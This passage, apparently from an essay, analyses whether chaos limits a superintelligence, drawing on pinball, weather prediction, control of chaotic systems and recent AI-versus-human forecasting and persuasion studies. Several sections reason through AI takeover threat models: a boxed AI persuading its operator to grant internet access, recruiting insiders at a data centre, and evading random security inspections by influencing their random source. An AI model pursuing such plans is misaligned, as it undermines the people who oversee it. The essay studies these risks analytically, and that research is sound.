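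Let b be how far off-centre the ball is when it meets a disk, and θ the angle between its path and a line perpendicular to the disk's surface. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the ball's position changes the angle by dθ = db / (R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle as it arrived, which makes the error in its new direction 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is wrong by at least

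2L dθ = (2L/R) · db / cos θ ≥ (2L/R) · db = 5 db.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five or more. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk could miss it.

A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path for only about three bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times better, would add fewer than nine bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and ln(1,000,000) / ln 5 ≈ 8.6. A further millionfold improvement would again add fewer than nine.

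Atomic precision is a sensible practical limit, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms that never stop jiggling. Heninger argues that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out any finer precision, but for a steel ball weighing about 80 grams, the principle would allow errors as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Even at that quantum limit, the prediction horizon would be only about 22 bounces.

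AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with tic-tac-toe, which leaves no room to improve on human play, and chess, which leaves a lot. People are bad at predicting a pinball's path because of a physical limit that thinking harder would not remove.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and send it back to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. A machine with faster reactions and better aim could presumably do this for longer than any human. High scores can therefore be possible even when the ball's motion can't be predicted far ahead.

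### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather is the best-studied chaotic system. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that forecasts for the middle latitudes are useful for about 10 days, up from 7 three decades earlier. They ran a leading European forecasting model with initial errors a tenth of their current size and estimated that this improvement would add at most five days. In one test, forecasts that started from almost the same conditions on 24 December 2015 differed after 15 days about as much as the weather on randomly chosen days at that time of year. One predicted slightly mild weather for northern Europe, which actually had a severe cold spell.

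If tenfold more accurate measurements add five days to a forecast, errors double about every day and a half. By the horizon formula, another tenfold improvement should add another five days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to those larger systems. Meteorologists have long thought that this limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks, even with nearly perfect measurements.

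In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested how far ahead weather can be predicted using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched what had happened. With the best starting conditions, the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim take this as a sign that large-scale weather may be predictable for at least a month.

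However, they found those starting conditions with hindsight, and nobody knows how to find them in advance. When they gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment may therefore have made up for faults in GraphCast. In a separate test, small errors in GraphCast still doubled about once a day.

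AI weather models may also understate how chaotic the atmosphere is. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four recent models that forecast well had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the reason is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, errors grew about eight times faster than in an AI trained only on the model's large-scale variables. An AI trained on complete data reproduced this fast growth, but its forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse.

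This is somewhat encouraging for planners, because it suggests that they can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data, whereas today's models learn from about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today, which is not how neural networks work. A limit on one method may not apply to a cleverer one, but the limit in pinball comes from the physics and applies to every method.

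### The case against unlimited power

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything and the forces acting on it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) suspect that many people picture a superintelligence similarly. They argue that skill at most tasks depends on predicting the results of one's actions. Nobody can measure the present perfectly, and where the world is chaotic, even atomic-scale uncertainty can soon grow large enough to matter. Some skills therefore have a low ceiling, however much thought or computing power an agent has.

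The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details are not, as with the average temperature in July. But some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour, or change their pattern unpredictably, and then even the statistics are hard to forecast.

AI Impacts' most important example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that errors in such activity grow by a factor of e in less than a second. If so, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original's activity almost at once. This would defeat one imagined method of manipulation, in which an AI simulates a particular person, tries thousands of messages on the simulation and sends the one that works.

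Heninger and Johnson admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or how much the chaos affects behaviour. Two copies of a person could have quite different patterns of neural activity and still give the same answer to "What is your name?" AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, and thinks people predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. It suspects that the best possible predictions of a person rely on rules of thumb like this, and that a superintelligence would not be hugely better at using them. AI Impacts had not yet checked this guess in the obvious way, by looking at how far the most skilled human manipulators can get.

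The argument is also weaker when the AI can choose its targets. If one person in 10,000 falls for a fraudulent email, someone who sends a million can expect about a hundred victims without knowing who they will be. An AI that could use help from anyone could rely on the same statistics. It would have more difficulty if it needed a particular person, such as the head of security at a data centre, to do a specific thing on a given day.

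### Where extra intelligence pays

Barak and Edelman make a broader argument from unpredictability in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI may far surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, where people can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits. But running a company or a country requires strategies whose value may not be clear for years, and they argue that the world is too unpredictable over that length of time for a brilliant strategist to do much better than a competent one.

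Barak and Edelman compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because both have equally good engineers and neither can see far ahead. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI whose strategy could not be explained, like a chess engine that sacrifices its queen for reasons that depend on an enormous tree of possible moves.

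They argue that the skill needed for the best possible prediction rises with the length of the forecast and then falls, because beyond some point sophisticated methods do no better than simple rules that anyone reasonably capable can apply. As evidence, they cite the Swedish test results, in which doctors scored higher than politicians and chief executives.

AI Impacts thinks this is partly wrong. Finding the best rules for a chaotic situation and knowing when to use them can be very hard, so the skill required doesn't necessarily fall. But the marginal benefit of intelligence, or how much an agent gains from a little more of it, does fall. If chief executives also need charisma, and few people have a great deal of both, companies will trade some intelligence for charisma where the marginal benefit of intelligence is low. This would explain the Swedish scores equally well.

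The benefit changes with the length of the forecast. Suppose errors double every day. An ordinary planner starts with an error a thousandth of the tolerable size, and a better planner starts with a millionth.

| Days ahead | Ordinary planner's error (share of tolerable) | Better planner's error (share of tolerable) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | About 100% | 0.1% |
| 15 | Useless | 3% |
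| 20 | Useless | About 100% |
| 25 | Useless | Useless |

Both planners know enough at five days and nothing useful at 25. The better planner gains most in between, when only the ordinary planner is guessing. Barak and Edelman may be right that the next decade is too far ahead for anyone to plan strategy. But AI Impacts doubts their conclusion that people with AI helpers could keep up with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. The argument is a reason to think the gap is smaller than one might expect, but it doesn't show that the gap is close to zero.

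### Plans that need little prediction

A common reply is that this argument would also rule out things people have already done. People live in the same chaotic world as any AI would, and they have still reached the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found most of the regularities worth finding, and continuing scientific progress suggests that they haven't. This reply defeats the idea that chaos makes AI harmless, but not Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that some tasks have a low limit on performance while others leave plenty of room for improvement.

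Planners can also choose plans that don't depend on how unpredictable events turn out. A reader of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. Similarly, money and computing power are useful in almost any future, so an AI could collect them without knowing which future it would face. Cortés could not have foreseen the smallpox epidemic or the Spanish force that came to arrest him, but he kept going after his plans failed.

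Preparing for many possible futures takes resources, though. A household that stocks food for a bad winter must be able to buy more than it expects to eat, and Cortés survived his worst defeat because he had allies to retreat to and ships bringing more men. An agent with few resources can't maintain many backup plans, so it depends more on its predictions being right. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle for the strong claim than for the conditional claim.

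### Steering a chaotic system

Control can sometimes replace prediction. A pendulum standing upside down on its pivot normally falls over, because the slightest tilt grows exponentially. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright. The shaking pushes a tilted rod alternately away from the upright position and back towards it. The rod wobbles in time with the shaking and leans slightly further during the pushes back, which makes those pushes stronger on average. They also overcome gravity if

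a²ω² > 2gl,

where a is how far the pivot moves to each side of its middle position, ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the pendulum's length. A 20 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way needs about 32 shakes per second. The motor doesn't measure or predict anything. An upside-down pendulum is merely unstable, not chaotic, but it has the same problem of growing errors, and the shaking removes it.

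Controlling a truly chaotic system usually requires feedback, which means measuring the system and correcting it. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating cycles, but soon leaves them if nothing corrects it. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed waiting until the system comes near a suitable cycle and then holding it there with small adjustments. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reports that the method has worked on a laser, an electronic circuit, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction, among other systems. The corrections can be smaller than the random disturbances. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) reports that, in a simplified model of a heated fluid, corrections of at most 0.055 units kept the flow from settling into an unwanted steady state, despite disturbances of up to 0.080 units.

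A controller may not need to intervene all the time either. In *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2019) designed one that acts only when an extreme event is about to happen.

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict can also make it easier to influence. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a tropical cyclone and a controller that received only imperfect measurements of it. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed some water vapour from the air near the sea surface. This weakened the storm in five of six versions of the experiment, including some in which the controller treated only small patches about 250 km from the centre. Nobody can do this to a real cyclone yet, partly because it would require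 cutting evaporation in those patches by a quarter to a half and moving the equipment every hour.

The controller needed to forecast only one hour ahead because it could then measure the storm again. In general, a controller has to gain information at least as fast as the chaos destroys it. For the pinball, this is ln 5 / ln 2, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. If the controller loses contact, the system soon departs from the intended course. One LessWrong reader found this mildly reassuring, because if an AI had to keep talking to someone to control them, a retreat in the countryside might break its influence.

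An AI trying to steer a society would also face people steering in other directions. They could counter its small nudges with less intelligence than it took to plan them, if they noticed in time, and frequent interventions are easier to detect than a single one. But an AI that already ran a company's computers or talked to millions of people every day would have the measurements and the opportunities to act that control requires.

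### Seeing further than a rival

An agent in a contest only needs to see further ahead than its opponent. In the table above, the better planner has ten days of useful forecasts that the ordinary planner lacks, and could use them, for example, to buy grain before a drought. Small advantages also add up. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets, even though they can't predict any single bet with confidence.

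For this to work, the opponent has to keep betting, and people who keep losing usually stop or change the rules. They can also deliberately make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a security team inspects an AI's activity on randomly chosen days, one in ten on average. A plan that needs 30 days without an inspection has only a 4 percent chance of success (0.9³⁰), however intelligent the AI is, unless it can read or influence the source of the random numbers. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive might therefore do better by limiting how much any long plan can achieve than by trying to out-plan the AI.

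### Which plans chaos rules out

AI Impacts describes a kind of story that chaos makes impossible. An AI locked in a box says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow, and at the end the AI has factories that can kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict exactly how a long series of people would react to each other, with no chance to make corrections along the way. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

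A plan that depends on many steps will usually fail even if each step is quite reliable. If a plan has 50 steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 0.5 percent of the time. But if the AI can see whether each step has worked and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the whole plan about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failure doesn't expose the AI, which is optimistic for a plan that people would want to stop.

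Chaos therefore doesn't rule out any plan that an agent can carry out in short stages and correct as it goes, such as breaking into computers, earning money or developing a weapon through repeated experiments. It also doesn't rule out attacks whose details don't matter much. For example, someone who wants to cause a blackout doesn't need to predict which streets will lose power first.

An AI whose only contact with the world is a conversation with its operator could still correct itself as they talked, because it would see each reply before choosing what to say next. It could not steer what the operator did after leaving the room. Its best plan would probably be to ask for something that let it see and do a little more, such as internet access, and then plan again. Chaos would not prevent this, so the outcome would depend mainly on how persuasive the AI was and how careful the operator was.

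## Tests of AI against skilled humans at forecasting and persuasion

An AI that plans in short stages and has only its operator to talk to would depend heavily on forecasting and persuasion. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give these two skills as examples of tasks at which AI would not greatly outperform people. They think relatively few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations are so severe that AI can do far better. In many other tasks, they argue, chance makes some error unavoidable, and people already do nearly as well as is possible.

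*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, quotes in full two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They think this is particularly true of teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

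Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has never found a decisive argument against this. He thinks forecasting is a good test of whether AI can far surpass humans at other skills. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, it may also stall near the human level in persuasion and research. If it far surpasses them, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same with other skills.

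### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

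Suppose the best possible estimate of an event's probability is p, and a forecaster says f. The forecaster's average score is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability f, the forecaster's expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². No forecaster can remove the first term, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's unavoidable error. The second term is the headroom, the part that better forecasting could remove. If p is 0.3, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 0.4 averages 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score. Nobody knows p for an election or a war, so nobody can calculate the headroom directly, and the practical test is whether anyone can beat the best humans.

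### Parity on ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran large forecasting tournaments and found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, consistently did better than everyone else. The test ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on future events or estimate how likely they are. Programs generate the other half from data such as stock prices and records of armed conflict.

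In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 percent of the time. The system also ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. The institute considers the results better evidence of a tie than of an AI lead.

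Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even the tie. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human scores all come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the AI systems have answered entirely different questions from the humans. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

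Another objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current market price for each platform question, which is already a good estimate of the probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum writer, calculates how well someone would do by copying the price. The table uses ForecastBench's index, 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)), so higher is better.

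| Forecaster | Index on platform questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus had corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Both saw the prices, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi matched the superforecasters. But both added only a little to what a crowd of people already knew, so ForecastBench shows less about how well an AI would forecast where no market exists.

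The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the AI at one point put the chance below 90 percent. One correct call is weak evidence of better judgment, though Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

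### Professionals against bots

Good Judgment praised the forecasting website Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and noted that the professional forecasters there had always beaten AI by a large margin. Results published a few weeks later showed that the professionals had lost most of that lead.

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and many bots (automated forecasting programs) answer the same questions. In spring 2026, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Metaculus gave the professionals three days for each question and let them discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. It compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

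If the bots gave the actual outcome probability b and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' score for that question is 100 × ln(b/h). A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
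| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

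Two sides can tie in such a tournament even if one is better at forecasting. If one side always gives the best possible forecast and the other says 55 percent whenever the right answer is 50 percent, the worse side's Brier score is higher by 0.0525 when the event fails to happen and lower by 0.0475 when it happens, so on average it loses by only 0.0025. It would take about 1,600 questions for that gap to reach twice its typical random error, and the two teams shared only 99 scored questions in spring 2026. FutureEval can therefore rule out a gap as wide as the one in 2025, but it could easily miss a modest lead for either side.

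A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, far worse than the top ten. Adding bots didn't help when they were worse than the ones already on the team, so an AI would not necessarily forecast better by running many copies of itself.

The Metaculus Cup, in which humans and bots compete individually, has been just as close. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August, including first. A cup has about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

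### A low ceiling or too little practice

De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. AI has made more progress on those problems than any mathematician had, so it is odd that it has only matched the best human forecasters.

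Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that trained humans are already near the limit, so AI can match them but has little room to do better. The small margins over market prices on ForecastBench and the tiny change between the last two FutureEval seasons both fit this.

An alternative explanation is that forecasting is harder to practise than mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so an AI system can make a huge number of attempts and learn from every one. A forecast may take months to come true or fail, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality, since an event with a 70 percent chance of happening does not happen 30 percent of the time. Developers can use past events instead, but they have to make sure the model does not already have information about what happened.

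Some evidence suggests that the bots could still improve. Metaculus tested eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. The best of the bots that reasoned more scored 11.3, while its partner scored 4.6. De Neufville says that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident and occasionally misapply probability. Since they tie with professionals despite these flaws, they would probably do better than professionals if developers fixed the flaws, unless the flaws barely lower their scores.

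He also thinks forecasting depends less on hard-to-explain judgment than he used to believe. People often use judgment because proper research would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. This speed helps most when the relevant information exists but nobody has had time to collect it.

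More diligent research may help less with distant events. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock reports that the accuracy of the experts he had studied fell towards chance about five years ahead. Skill did help people forecast further ahead, since superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But part of the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast may be physical, in which case practice would not remove it. The questions in FutureEval's spring tournament all had answers within about five months, so its results give little evidence about whether AI could forecast further ahead than people over the years that a slow takeover might require.

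A fast-improving AI would also tie with skilled humans at the moment it overtook them, if their level stayed the same. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether AI stops at that level. For now, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds, but by a much smaller margin than in mid-2025.

### What a good forecaster can earn

A forecaster that is no better than the best humans can still be valuable if it works faster. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another company, FutureSearch, says it has beaten the stock market by 25 percent with investments that don't depend on whether the market rises. These are the founders' own claims. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 16 doublings, and someone who bet everything on each of a series of fair coin tosses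 would manage that about once in 65,000 attempts. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one trader, but a more likely one if thousands try and only the winners talk about it.

Alexander thinks the profits come largely from speed. A good human forecaster may need hours to find one mispriced bet, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked the founder of Preseen whether his AI could repeat its profits, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy profits from mispriced bets and similar AIs were competing for the rest.

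Forecasts also bring influence only if someone acts on them. Alexander asked both companies' systems how likely it was that the US and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI that included computer checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1 and 2.2 percent. He supports such a treaty, and he admits that he kept hoping for it and decided the question was outside what the systems were good at.

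### Single messages and the apparent ceiling

Until recently, the evidence on persuasion also supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write short messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. Two of the best models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was probably dozens of times smaller. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

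Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The best models already did this perfectly, so the researchers expected persuasiveness to stop improving soon.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reached a similar result. It combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the results varied widely between studies, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. The review came out in December 2025 but covered only studies from before late May, with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so it is weak evidence about later systems.

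### What makes a conversation persuasive

AI was much more persuasive in conversation than through a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

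The gains from size were again small, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points of persuasion. How developers trained the model afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would add at that rate. In another test, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

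Giving some of the models details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion added only 0.4 points on average. This gives little support to the idea that an AI could win people over by finding each person's particular weakness, although the models knew far less about each person than a close colleague would.

The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did less well. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

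*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested the same instruction about facts on newer models and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. In the same study, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a video from a real campaign raised it by 13.5. The comparison gave AI an advantage, because the video lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions.

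### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, practised on real participants and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

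The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

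AI won on all ten issues, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was demonstrably more persuasive than AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching in two four-hour sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

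The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children competed with AI to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

### An advantage in volume

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

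This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's idea. Word for word, the best humans were about as persuasive as AI, as one would expect if human persuaders were already close to the limit. The slowed-down AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it had more exchanges per conversation (6.4 against 4.7). However, the researchers had told it to persuade by providing information, and an AI trained to make the most of 50 words might do better.

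In practice, an AI would have no reason to slow down. To write 300 relevant words almost instantly, it has to know the subject and pick arguments that answer what the other person just said, as well as produce text quickly. Its speed is a real advantage, but people could partly copy it by preparing long answers or using an AI of their own. The experiments prevented this by not allowing anyone to paste in text. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly had people with automated tools in mind, at least for forecasting.

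The advantage might also be smaller in speech. People talk at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters wrote, and an AI cannot usefully talk much faster than people can listen. The 2026 experiments used only text, so they did not test persuasion by voice or face to face, where a person's standing and warmth may count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters. One of them, IBM's Project Debater, argued aloud on stage against the champion debater Harish Natarajan in 2019 and lost the audience vote, but it was much less capable than today's models, so its defeat is weak evidence of how they would do.

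The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks it is good news for human reasonableness if facts are what persuade people, according to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. The 2026 experiments give this view only limited support. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also hardly tell when their partner was making things up, so a long list of confident claims may simply look like a strong case.

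### From changing an opinion to winning loyalty

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they offered participants another £1 bonus. Those who had talked to AI or a canvasser did not donate a detectably larger share of it than the others.

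These results don't refute the prediction about persuasion as it was worded, mostly because researchers have not tested it. The prediction concerned getting people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion about government policy, and someone who donates 20 pence of a £1 bonus to help children loses money but may be glad to have done it. However, the reason behind the prediction, that trained humans are already near the limit of persuasion, looks wrong for written conversation at natural speed.

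A useful ally in an AI takeover would have to do much more than the participants did. A technician who secretly gave an AI access to a data centre would risk prison, and would have to keep helping for months while colleagues, family and perhaps other AI systems argued against it. In the experiments, nobody argued the other side during the conversation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger for about 14 minutes. People with something to lose may be much harder to persuade, especially if they have no reason to trust the speaker.

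Average effects matter less if an AI could talk to millions of people and needed only a few to respond, as senders of fraudulent emails do. This approach requires access to many people, so it supports the conditional claim. The companies that build AI systems control much of this access, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for.

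An AI with a single operator would have to persuade that particular person. It might have months of daily conversation to do so, and could become a trusted colleague. A single chat between strangers is poor evidence of whether the AI would succeed, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

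## AI agents acting in the world

Tests of forecasting and persuasion measure one skill at a time, and the researchers decide in advance which actions the AI can take. An agent trying to gain power would have to combine many skills over months while dealing with people who had their own plans. Running a small business requires some of this on a modest scale.

### A shop in the office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

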